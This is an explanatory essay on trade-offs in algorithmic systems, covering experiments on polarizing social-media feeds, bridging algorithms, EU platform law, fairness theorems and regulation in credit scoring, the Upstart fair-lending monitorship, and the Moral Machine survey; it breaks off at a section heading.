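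Language models have made it possible to score what a post says as well as who wrote it. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (Jia et al., 2023) translates social scientists' measures of anti-democratic attitudes into an objective function for ranking. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski et al., 2024) applied the method to real feeds on X, in an experiment that *Science* published in 2025 under another title. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts that expressed at least four counted as polarizing, and these made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

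The researchers recruited Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 of them finished the study. A browser extension left their feeds unchanged for three days. For the next seven, it moved polarizing posts down for some users and added more for others, while control groups kept the ordinary feed. Afterwards everyone rated their feelings about the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who saw fewer polarizing posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. People who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues equate the 2.1-degree effect with about three years of the long-term rise in Americans' hostility to the other party.

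The researchers found no statistically significant effect on engagement and concluded that any effect is probably small. However, the data are also consistent with a larger effect on sharing. The reshare rate was 0.46% among users shown fewer polarizing posts, compared with 0.74% in their control group, and 1.07% among users shown more, compared with 0.52% in theirs. Both differences could be due to chance, but a company that depends on sharing would want a larger trial before concluding that showing fewer polarizing posts doesn't reduce it.

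*Bridging* takes a different approach. A bridging algorithm promotes content that has support among people who have disagreed in the past, as *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* (2024) defines it. X uses one for Community Notes, the corrections that volunteers write for misleading posts. Other volunteers rate whether a note is helpful, and the software explains each rating with a sum:

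predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The algorithm estimates all these numbers from the ratings alone. If the people who like a note tend to agree about other notes too, the viewpoint term accounts for their support, so the note's helpfulness score stays low. In the original version, a note needed a helpfulness score of about 0.4 to appear.

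Suppose 70 raters lean one way and 30 the other. In the larger group, 63 raters approve of one note and 42 approve of a second. In the smaller group, 6 approve of the first and 18 approve of the second. The first note has more votes, 69 to 60, but the software would favour the second because 60% of each group approved of it, while the first had the approval of 90% of one group and 20% of the other. This protects a minority of raters from being outvoted, but an accurate note on a bitterly divisive subject may never appear. Community Notes decides only which corrections readers see under a post, which is a smaller task than ranking the posts themselves.

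### Five rankings over six months

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested several such ideas side by side. Their browser extension changed what 9,386 Americans saw on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. A control group kept the platforms' own rankings, and the others got one of five alternatives:

- Move up posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
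- Do the same, and move down insults and moral outrage.
- Replace some political posts with ones that defy stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans.
- Replace political posts with ones that a language model expects average members of both parties to value.
- Add news on topics the user follows, from 95 credible outlets with varied politics.

Taken together, the five rankings reduced *affective polarization*, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one, by 1.5 degrees. On the broader index that the researchers chose in advance, the reduction was a tiny 0.027 standard deviations. The second and fifth rankings had statistically significant individual effects of 0.042 and 0.044 standard deviations. Part of the overall change came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, which not everyone would count as progress. The rankings had no detectable effect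 on support for political violence, well-being or, surprisingly, knowledge of the news.

Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Stray and colleagues infer that a platform is not necessarily on the Pareto frontier between what is good for society and for business. If the result for X holds up, X's ranking could have been better for both. The result might not hold up on phones, where most people use social media and the extension did not work.

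Users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of the fall came from the ranking that added news (0.068) and the one that challenged stereotypes (0.064). The news ranking also reduced polarization the most, though only a little, so here the goals of reducing hostility and satisfying users conflict. The ranking that moved insults down reduced polarization almost as much without a significant fall in satisfaction, so it looks better than the news ranking on this evidence.

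Testing five rankings on ten outcomes gives many chances for a small effect to appear by luck. Luck is less likely here because the researchers announced their main analysis beforehand, all five estimates were in the same direction, and Piccardi and colleagues had found a similar effect with a different method. An effect could grow if a platform adopted one of these rankings for everyone, because politicians and publishers would then have a reason to write differently.

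### Who loses reach

A bridging algorithm ranks posts higher when different groups agree on them. Space at the top of a feed is limited, so the algorithm must reduce the reach of people whose message only one group accepts. Some of them are trolls, but others may be residents of a small district who complain about the police to a city that mostly trusts the police. Their posts would rank low until the rest of the city agreed with them, which is less likely if the city never sees the posts. Helberger's critical model would rank the same posts near the top. Facebook employees had a similar argument about the angry emoji, in which one pointed out that posts that make people angry might be essential to protest movements against corrupt regimes.

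Scoring posts for democratic attitudes raises a similar problem. A voter who thinks her party should stop compromising has said nothing undemocratic, but opposition to bipartisan cooperation is one of the eight things Piccardi and colleagues' language model checks for. The threshold of four protects her if that is all she says, but it also means that a post with three of the eight loses no reach, while a post with four loses as much as a post with all eight. The researchers found no significant difference between the effects on Democrats and Republicans, but they measured effects on people who read posts, not on the people who write them. If one party's supporters write more of the posts the model flags, they will lose more reach, and they will probably call it censorship whatever the reason for the difference.

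### How a feed changes its users

All these rankings take people's preferences as given, but a feed may change the preferences its users later judge it by. Suppose that in January a user rates a calm feed 6 out of 10 and an angry one 4. After six months with the calm feed, her ratings would be the same. After six months with the angry one, she would be used to it and rate it 7 and the calm one 3. If a company gives each feed to a group of users like her and asks them in July to rate the one they had, the angry feed will win, 7 to 6, even though both groups preferred the calm one in January.

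It isn't obvious which of a user's opinions should count. People's tastes can change for good reasons, and someone who learns to enjoy foreign news has not been manipulated. In 2022, Carroll, who also worked on the Twitter study, and colleagues proposed comparing the changes in taste that a ranking causes with those that would happen under a neutral ranking, and penalizing the ranking for the difference. They tested this on simulated users. Somebody would still have to choose the neutral ranking, and even a chronological feed favours whoever posts most often.

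The best evidence that feeds have lasting effects comes from Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, in which switching off X's ranking did not undo its effect on people's views. They offer the plausible explanation that users began following conservative activists while the ranking was on and kept following them afterwards, so the activists' posts also appeared in the chronological feed. Milli and colleagues warn that their own comparison has the same problem, because Twitter's ranking had already influenced whom their participants followed.

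Other good evidence shows small effects or none. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election. The users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. Nyhan and colleagues (2023) showed more than 23,000 Facebook users about a third less content from like-minded sources and also found no effect on polarization. Even Gauthier and colleagues found no change in how people felt about the other party. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, users who saw fewer polarizing posts were less angry and sad while they scrolled, but the difference had disappeared by the final survey.

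Bagchi and colleagues (2024) objected that Meta had emergency measures against misinformation in place during Guess and colleagues' study, so the ordinary feed used for comparison contained less misinformation than usual. This weakens the result but doesn't reverse it. A more general limitation is that every experiment here changed only its own participants' feeds, not what everyone else wrote. If the Polish party was telling the truth, ranking may have its largest effect on what politicians say, which would reach the control group too.

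Changing a news feed's ranking for a few weeks or months seems to shift attitudes by one or two points on a 100-point scale, and often by too little to detect, but nobody has measured the effect of a change lasting ten years.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act treats ranking partly as a matter of information and partly as a source of risk. Under Article 27, online platforms must explain in plain language the main criteria their recommender systems use and why some matter more than others. They don't have to publish the weights. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have further duties, which began to apply in August 2023. Article 38 obliges them to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling the user. (Whether that much choice is enough depends on who ought to settle the trade-off.)

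Articles 34 and 35 also require these companies to assess, at least once a year, the risks their services pose, including risks to fundamental rights, elections and public debate, public health, and physical and mental well-being. They must consider how their recommender systems contribute to these risks and take reasonable and proportionate measures to reduce them, which may include changing the ranking. Outside auditors check their compliance, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

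The Act does not specify how much engagement a company must give up for a given improvement in public debate, or which of Helberger's models the debate should resemble. A platform could claim to have reduced the risk whether it showed the three parties' posts in proportion to their seats or in equal shares.

The Commission mostly avoided this question in its early decisions. In early 2025 it began to examine whether X had manipulated its algorithm to make posts on some subjects more visible, according to Punto Informatico's *X spiega come funziona la visibilità dei post*. That December it fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act, for misleading blue checkmarks, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. In January 2026 it extended its investigation to X's switch to a ranking system based on Grok, the company's own AI model.

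The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta, and in October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered the company to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram choose a feed without profiling and to stop switching them back to the profiled feed when they reopened the app.

The Commission came closest to judging what purpose a ranking should serve in February 2026, when it announced preliminary findings against TikTok. It objected to the app's addictive design, including endless scrolling, autoplay and a highly personalized recommender system, and said that TikTok had not properly assessed the harm to users' well-being, particularly children's. Its suggested remedies included screen breaks, both day and night, and changes to the recommender system.

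## Granting and refusing credit

Lenders eventually learn whether their predictions were right, because borrowers either repay or default. This makes repayment a better proxy than a click on a news feed, at least for the people who got a loan. But a credit score can predict repayment equally well for two groups and still lead the lender to turn away a much larger share of the applicants who would have repaid in one of them, so equal reliability is not a sufficient test of fairness.

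### A score, a cut-off and two errors

A *credit score* ranks applicants by how likely they are to repay. A model calculates it from records such as missed payments, existing debts and the length of a person's credit history. The lender sets a *cut-off* and approves the applicants who score above it. The lender can err by refusing someone who would have repaid or by lending to someone who defaults. A higher cut-off makes the first error more common and the second less common.

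In a hypothetical example, a lender earns $100 on each repaid loan and loses $400 on each default, so it breaks even if 80% of borrowers repay. Its credit score has two levels. High scorers repay 90% of the time, so a loan to one earns $50 on average. Low scorers repay 50% of the time, so a loan to one loses $150 on average. The lender therefore approves only high scorers. In doing so, it treats avoiding one default as worth giving up four good loans, and it gives no weight to the harm a refusal does to the applicant.

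Two groups, A and B, each have 1,000 applicants. Group A has 800 high scorers and group B has 400.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High scorers who would repay / default | 720 / 80 | 360 / 40 |
| Low scorers who would repay / default | 100 / 100 | 300 / 300 |
| Good borrowers refused | 100 of 820 (12%) | 300 of 660 (45%) |
| Defaulters approved | 80 of 180 (44%) | 40 of 340 (12%) |

The score is *calibrated*, meaning people with the same score repay at the same rate, whatever their group. The lender also treats everyone with the same score alike. Yet a good borrower in group B is almost four times as likely to be turned away. A larger share of group B's good borrowers have low scores, and the lender can't tell them from the low scorers who would default.

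To bring group B's rate of wrongful refusals down to 12%, the lender would have to approve about 439 of that group's low scorers, of whom about 220 would default. The new loans would lose about $65,900, more than the $60,000 the lender earned on all its original loans. The lender would approve 84% of group B and 80% of group A, but only 69% of approved borrowers in group B would repay, compared with 90% in group A. The lender could instead equalize the wrongful-refusal rates by refusing 303 of group A's high scorers, which would help nobody in group B.

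A real lender never sees whether the people it refused would have repaid. It would have to estimate the table's figures for low scorers from similar people who got loans, or lend to some low scorers as a test.

### Why the measures conflict

The conflict isn't peculiar to these numbers. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider three conditions, which for a credit score would be:

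- Calibration: in each group, 90% of the people with a score of 90% repay, and so on for every other score.
- Balance for good borrowers: the people who repay have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for defaulters: the people who default have the same average score in both groups.

They prove that a score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or both groups repay at the same rate. The same is true of a human loan officer's estimates. Even meeting all three approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal repayment rates.

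If a score is calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of people who repay, counting 90% as 0.9. Good borrowers who score below 1 therefore leave a shortfall, and the defaulters' scores must add up to the same amount. In the example, group A's 820 good borrowers average 0.85, a shortfall of 122, and its 180 defaulters average 0.68, which also comes to 122. In group B, the averages are 0.72 and 0.55, and both totals are 186. If the averages were the same in both groups, the totals could match only if the groups had the same number of good borrowers per defaulter, but group A has 4.6 and group B has 1.9. A score that predicts every outcome perfectly avoids the problem because both totals are zero.

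Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proves a similar result for yes-or-no decisions. She was studying COMPAS, software that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that it labelled black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Its defenders replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova showed that the first finding followed from the second, because 51% of the black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the white ones. Her formula is:

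FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For a lender, p is the share of a group who would default, and PPV is the share of refused applicants who would default. FPR is the share of good borrowers whom the lender refuses, and FNR is the share of defaulters whom it approves. PPV is 50% in both groups, so the middle term is 1.

- Group A: 0.18/0.82 × 1 × 100/180 = 12%
- Group B: 0.34/0.66 × 1 × 300/340 = 45%

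If refusals are equally reliable in both groups but default rates differ, the false positive rate and the false negative rate can't both be equal across the groups. A lender that wants equal error rates has to accept refusals that are less reliable for one group than for the other.

### What the theorems do not show

The theorems don't determine which measure a lender should use. Kleinberg and colleagues make no recommendation, and Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. The theorems also take repayment rates as given, although lenders may have helped lower group B's rate by charging it more interest.

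They also do not show that the gap has to be large. Suppose the lender in the example starts using records of rent payments, which split each group's low scorers into two halves, one repaying at 90% and the other at 10%. It can then approve 900 people in group A and 700 in group B. It refuses 1.2% of group A's good borrowers and 4.5% of group B's, so the gap falls from 33 percentage points to about 3. The approved borrowers still repay at 90%, and the lender earns more. The measures still conflict, but choosing between them makes much less difference.

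In *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found that US credit scores predict default less precisely for historically underserved groups, mainly because those groups' credit files contain less information. They estimated that equally precise scores would roughly halve the disparities in mortgage approvals. This estimate is less certain than the finding about the scores because it comes from an economic model of the mortgage market.

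Other writers deny that a lender needs to choose between the measures. Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) that error rates are a poor guide to discrimination because they depend on who else is in the group. If another 400 low scorers from group A applied for loans, group A's rate of wrongful refusals would rise from 12% to 29%, even though the lender treated nobody differently. The philosopher Brian Hedden (2021) imagines people who each carry a coin with a known chance of landing heads. Predicting each flip from that chance seems perfectly fair, but if the people are divided between two rooms, the predictions can violate every common statistical measure of fairness except calibration.

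Calibration alone isn't enough, though. If the lender ignored everything it knew about group B's applicants and gave them all a score of 66%, the score would still be calibrated, and the lender would refuse the whole group. Corbett-Davies and Goel give a similar warning about lenders who judge people by their neighbourhood. Hedden's example is also more convincing for coins than for people, since no lender or government made the coins land tails.

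In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022), Ben Green argues that the theorems seem so restrictive because they cover one decision in isolation. He would look at why the groups differ and how the decision affects people. For credit, this could mean helping group B's applicants build savings, or making sure they don't lose a home or a job because of a refusal. These measures could do more than any cut-off, but a lender with 2,000 applications to process still has to set one.

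### Tests on credit data

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro, 2016) tested several cut-off rules on about 300,000 US credit scores from 2003. It assumed a loan was profitable if the borrower's risk of default was below 18%, and compared each rule's profit with the most the lender could earn by setting a separate cut-off for each racial group.

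| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Approve the same share of good borrowers in each group | 92.8% |
| Equalize both error rates | 80.2% |
| Approve the same share of all applicants in each group | 69.8% |

The second rule, which Hardt and colleagues call *equal opportunity*, eliminated the invented lender's profit, but here it reduces profit by about 7%, probably because real scores have many levels. A lender can approve people just below its old cut-off, who are nearly as safe as those just above it, whereas the invented lender had nobody between 90% and 50%. Hardt and colleagues also see an advantage in making the lender bear the cost of poor predictions, because it then has a reason to improve them.

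The scores are now more than twenty years old, and the profits are calculated rather than taken from actual loans. *Fairness in credit scoring* (2022), by Nikita Kozodoi, Johannes Jacob and Stefan Lessmann, gives these results some support. The researchers compared a range of methods on several lending data sets and found that lenders could reduce disparities substantially while giving up fairly little profit. They also found that a score could approximately satisfy several fairness criteria at once. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because how close a score can come to meeting all the criteria depends on how much the groups' repayment rates differ and how loosely "approximately" is defined.

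### How a loan can harm the borrower

All these measures count approval as a benefit, but a borrower who defaults may end up worse off than if the lender had refused. Lydia Liu, Hardt and their colleagues examined this in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018). In their simulation, repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, so a loan raises the borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds.

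By those figures, a loan to one of the invented lender's high scorers raises the borrower's score by 52.5 points on average, and a loan to a low scorer lowers it by 37.5. The effect on group B depends on how many low scorers receive loans.

| Loans to group B | Average change per applicant |
|---|---|
| High scorers only | +21 points |
| High scorers and 439 low scorers | +4.5 points |
| Everyone | −1.5 points |

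Equalizing the rate of wrongful refusals would thus help about 220 people in group B, hurt about as many others, and cancel most of the group's gain. Liu and colleagues prove that rules requiring equal approval rates or equal opportunity can raise a disadvantaged group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. In their model, a lender that cares only about profit doesn't lower the average score, because the harm from a default, relative to the gain from a repayment, is greater for the lender than for the borrower. This lender is cautious to protect its own profit, and it may also refuse people whom a loan would have helped.

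The simulation covers one round of lending. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues (2020) ran similar lending models over many rounds and found that single-round results can be misleading about the long run. A credit score is also only a proxy for how well a person is doing, and it may not reflect why they borrowed.

In a field experiment that Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman reported in 2010, a South African lender agreed to reconsider a random selection of applicants it had narrowly rejected for short-term loans, at an annual interest rate of about 200%. Six to twelve months later, these applicants were more likely than those not selected to have kept their jobs, and their households were less likely to go hungry. The loans also seem to have been profitable. Even very expensive credit can therefore help people whom a lender would normally refuse. But these applicants were close to the cut-off,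 so the experiment provides little evidence about people with a 50% chance of default.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

American lenders generally can't set a different cut-off for each race, because the law treats using race in a credit model as intentional discrimination. They can instead look for a *less discriminatory alternative*, a model that serves their purpose about as well with a smaller gap between groups.

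The idea comes from the legal doctrine of *disparate impact*, under which a neutral policy can be unlawful because of its effects, even if nobody intended them. A court first asks whether the policy disproportionately harms a protected group, such as a race or sex. If it does, the lender must show that the policy serves a legitimate business need. Even then, the policy may be unlawful if an alternative would meet that need with less harm.

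The usual measure for the first step is the *adverse impact ratio*, which divides one group's approval rate by the other's. In the invented example it is 40% divided by 80%, or 0.5. By a common rule of thumb from employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

To find an alternative, a lender can train many versions of its model with different variables and settings, then compare them. It can also add the gap between groups to the model's objective function, so that training optimizes for both accuracy and a smaller gap. In *adversarial debiasing*, a second model detects disparities in the first and provides feedback to reduce them. Each method produces a set of models, and the lender has to choose one on the Pareto frontier between accuracy and the size of the gap.

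Suppose the invented lender finds a model that approves 780 people in group A and 480 in group B, and 89% of all these borrowers repay instead of 90%. The adverse impact ratio rises from 0.5 to about 0.62. The lender's profit falls from $60,000 to $56,700, and 20 fewer people in group A get loans. Whether this model serves the lender's purpose "about as well" depends on whether a $3,300 drop in profit matters.

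A search may also find a model that reduces disparity without losing accuracy. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Emily Black and colleagues point out that many models can be equally accurate overall while making different mistakes, so a developer who considers only accuracy may choose one with a needlessly large disparity. Talia Gillis, Vitaly Meursault and Berk Ustun (2024) built a method that either finds a less discriminatory model at a required level of performance or proves that none exists among models of a certain simple type. In consumer finance data, they found cases where the original model's disparity was unnecessary. The research group FinRegLab reported in 2023 that automated searches reduced disparities more, and with less loss of accuracy, than the older practice of removing suspect variables.

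Developers who have already tuned a model for accuracy can still expect to lose some, because any change moves the model away from the version that scored best. The studies find that the loss can be small, so the main practical question is how much loss is acceptable, which their results can't settle.

### The Upstart monitorship

An unusually open examination of a real lending model ended with this question. Upstart, an American company, runs a platform that uses machine learning to approve and price consumer loans. Its model considers where applicants went to college as well as their credit records. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organization, raised concerns that this would disadvantage graduates of historically Black and Hispanic-serving colleges. The three parties then appointed a law firm, Relman Colfax, as an independent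 monitor, and Upstart gave it access to the model and data.

Upstart had already switched from grouping colleges by average admission test scores to grouping them by graduates' income. It also adjusted the figures so that colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial minority would count the same on average as other colleges.

In *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022), the monitor, Relman Colfax, estimated applicants' race and compared approval rates. It looked for alternatives to the model whenever a group's approval rate was less than 90% of the comparison group's, a stricter threshold than the usual 80%. Only Black applicants fell below it. The monitor found no evidence that any single variable was standing in for race, though its method couldn't detect combinations of variables that might. Upstart called the disparities "an industry-wide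 challenge driven by decades of racial inequities", according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

The monitor then searched for other versions of the model, ruling out any that would create or worsen a substantial gap for another protected group. It found one that would probably have been viable and would have reduced the disparity for Black applicants. But Upstart had updated its model by then, so the monitor recommended that the company apply the same method to future versions.

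Upstart adopted most of the method but rejected the monitor's standard for how much accuracy an alternative could lose. The final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), describes the impasse. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the two standards differ. Suppose the existing model scores 80 for accuracy, though its true score could plausibly be from 78 to 82, and an alternative scores 79. The monitor would accept the alternative because 79 is within that range. Upstart would compare the two models directly. Models tested on the same applicants tend to do well or badly together, so the difference between them may be known quite precisely, say 1 point give or take 0.3. By that comparison, the alternative is clearly less accurate.

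Upstart argued that it had less room for error than a bank because its business depends on accurate predictions, and the lenders and investors who supply its capital are highly sensitive to that accuracy. Relman Colfax replied that a loss of accuracy can be statistically significant but too small to matter. Some lenders don't rebuild a model until its performance has dropped by 5%, so they can hardly call a smaller drop unacceptable when it would reduce a disparity. The firm warned that if an alternative model has to match the original's performance exactly, lenders will rarely adopt one, and testing risks becoming "window-dressing".

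Upstart's comparison is the better way to tell whether any accuracy is lost, but it doesn't show whether the loss matters. The monitor's range is also an imperfect test of that, because it depends on how precisely a lender measures accuracy. A lender with little data would have a wide range and would have to accept a large loss. A limit in dollars or extra defaults would be more direct. The monitor did estimate that an alternative model would probably have benefited Upstart directly, but could have hurt it indirectly through its effects on lenders and investors. When predicting only default, the alternative performed almost identically to the original. It lost accuracy when it also had to predict early repayment, which matters to investors because it reduces the interest they receive.

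Upstart said its own approach could also reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this. Both sides agreed that regulators should explain which alternatives they expect lenders to adopt.

### The American dispute over disparate impact

In 2020 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, or CFPB, set terms under which Upstart would research less discriminatory models. But in April 2026 it issued a rule that removes disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The rule took effect on 21 July. The agency had already stopped using disparate impact to supervise lenders, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

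Lenders still may not discriminate intentionally. Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* explains that this includes using a neutral criterion as a proxy for race or another protected characteristic in order to favour or disadvantage people. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, and it stops for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for *special purpose credit programmes*, which offer credit to groups that would otherwise struggle to get it.

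The legal argument is about whether Congress prohibited unintentional discrimination in credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims in employment and housing, partly because those statutes contain phrases such as "otherwise adversely affect", which refer to the results of an action. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) concludes that the credit statute has no such language. Opponents answer that the Court used "on the basis of" when it recognized disparate impact in employment in 1971, shortly before Congress used the same words for credit. The legislative history also supports them, since a 1976 Senate report said that courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices". The agency gives this little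 weight because it considers the text clear. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question.

The CFPB also worries that the threat of liability leads lenders to consider race when they design their policies, so as to avoid disparities, and discourages them from trying new methods. Supporters of the rule add that lenders already have every reason to lend to anyone creditworthy, and that regulators applied the old standard inconsistently. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the change. Many opponents argued that intent is hard to prove, especially when a lender uses an automated model. Some pointed out that the agency had given no examples of lenders considering race to avoid liability.

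The invented lender refuses 45% of group B's good borrowers without intending any harm, so it would pass a test of intent. Under the old test, a court would have asked whether another model could serve the lender about as well. The concern about race-conscious lending is strongest if the lender adjusts its model until approval rates match, and weaker if it chooses the fairer of two equally accurate models. But even then the lender has to compare the results by race, and some supporters of the rule would object to this too.

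Two groups of plaintiffs are challenging the rule. In May 2026 the National Fair Housing Alliance, the non-profit Rise Economy and two firms, BLDS and SolasAI, sued in Washington, D.C. (ABA Banking Journal, *Consumer groups, vendors sue CFPB over changes to fair lending enforcement*, 2026). Both firms help lenders test for discrimination, and BLDS worked on the Upstart monitorship, so they have a commercial interest as well as expertise. The plaintiffs call the rule arbitrary and beyond the agency's authority, and they want the court to vacate it (WTOP News, *Fair housing groups file lawsuit arguing a federal rule change removes protections*, 2026). In October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations filed a second suit (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

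If the plaintiffs win, lenders may still have some protection for what they did before the ruling, because the Act shields those who follow an official regulation in good faith, even if a court later strikes it down.

### What the states still require

Disparate impact remains part of the federal Fair Housing Act and many state laws, as Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* notes. Mortgage lenders in every state therefore still have reason to test their models for it. The federal change matters more for car loans, credit cards and most personal loans, which the housing law doesn't cover.

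Some states have become more active. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. She alleged that it had failed to test its automated underwriting for disparate impact and had used the default rates of applicants' colleges in a way that disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Earnest also had to improve its oversight and testing of its models. New Jersey adopted detailed rules on disparate impact, and the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block them, arguing that they push lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). A national lender may therefore have to search for less discriminatory models in one state even though the federal regulator does not treat the same disparity as a violation.

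### Credit scoring under European law

The European Union's AI Act classifies most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but exempts those used to detect fraud. Their developers must manage risks, document how the systems work, design them for human oversight and check their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Under strict conditions, they may process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect bias, which lets them measure error rates for different groups. Lenders must assess a system's effects on people's fundamental rights before first using it. Applicants who are refused credit because of the system's output can ask the lender to explain the system's role in the decision.

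These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

Other European laws already apply. EU law on racial equality prohibits *indirect discrimination*, in which a neutral practice puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. This test resembles the one that the CFPB has abandoned. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself count as an automated decision under data protection law if lenders rely heavily on the score.

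Since 20 November 2026, consumer credit rules have also given applicants the right to have a person review an automated assessment. The reviewer can correct a wrong date of birth or count income the model missed. But if the file is accurate and the model has already used everything in it, the reviewer cannot tell any better than the model which low scorers would have repaid.

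## Finding out which trade-offs people accept

Upstart and its monitor never agreed on how much accuracy a lender should give up to reduce a disparity. One way to settle such a question is to find out what the people affected would accept, and researchers have four main methods for doing this. The table applies each method to the invented speed limits, where moving from the middle limit to the low one prevents one death a year and adds 1,200,000 hours of travel.

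| Method | What people are asked | Who answers | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired choices | Do you prefer the middle limit or the low one? | A survey sample or anyone willing | Weights that fit the choices |
| Numerical questions | How many extra hours would you accept to avert one death? | Usually a survey sample | An exchange rate |
| Observed behaviour | Nothing | Anyone whose driving or spending leaves a record | An exchange rate inferred from what they did |
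| Deliberation | Which limit do you recommend, now that you have heard the evidence? | Usually a small panel | A recommendation with reasons |

Someone who picks the low limit shows only that a death averted is worth more than 1,200,000 hours to them, so researchers need many pairs of options to narrow the range. Researchers can get an exchange rate at once by asking people for a number, but few people have ever thought about one. Drivers' speeds reflect real decisions, but a driver who speeds may underestimate the danger. A panel has time to learn about the danger but costs far more per person than a survey.

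### Forty million choices

The largest collection of paired choices comes from the Moral Machine, an online game that Rahwan and others launched in June 2016. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) describe the game in *The Moral Machine experiment*. Each screen showed a self-driving car that would kill one group if it stayed on course and another if it swerved. Each group had one to five members, drawn from 20 characters that included a girl, a male executive, a homeless person and a dog. Users clicked on the outcome they preferred in each of 13 dilemmas.

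Twelve of the 13 dilemmas tested the effects of sex, age, fitness, social status, species and number, two for each, and the other was entirely random. The software also varied whether a group was in the car or on the road, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, and who would die if the car did nothing. Because several features changed at once, a single answer doesn't show why a user chose as they did, but over millions of answers the random differences cancel out, and researchers can estimate how much each feature matters. For age, the gap between the chances of sparing a young character and an old one was 49 percentage points, as it would be if users choosing between a young group and an old one spared the young about three times in four.

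By December 2017, about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made 39.61 million decisions. They most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. They also favoured pedestrians who crossed legally over those who crossed illegally, and executives over homeless people. They only weakly preferred to spare pedestrians over passengers and to leave the car on its course.

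Awad and colleagues then grouped 130 countries by the similarity of their answers. The Western group includes North America and much of Europe. The Eastern group includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern group includes Latin America, France and some countries with ties to France. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern group and much stronger in the Southern one. Users in the Southern group were also less inclined to put humans before pets. Users in countries with greater economic inequality treated rich and poor characters less equally.

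Anyone could play, so the players were not a representative sample of any country. Most were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college, and only 27% of those who gave their details were women. When the researchers reweighted the American answers to match the population's age, sex, income and education, only the preference between passengers and pedestrians changed direction. That is reassuring, but reweighting can't correct for other traits that make people want to play such a game.

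The dilemmas were also unrealistic because they left no uncertainty about anyone's age or who would die. In the accepted manuscript of their article, Awad and colleagues add that preferences may change once self-driving cars have killed identifiable people. They hoped the game would prompt governments to hold inclusive public consultations, and they warned policymakers not to treat its results as conclusive.

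### An option to treat people equally

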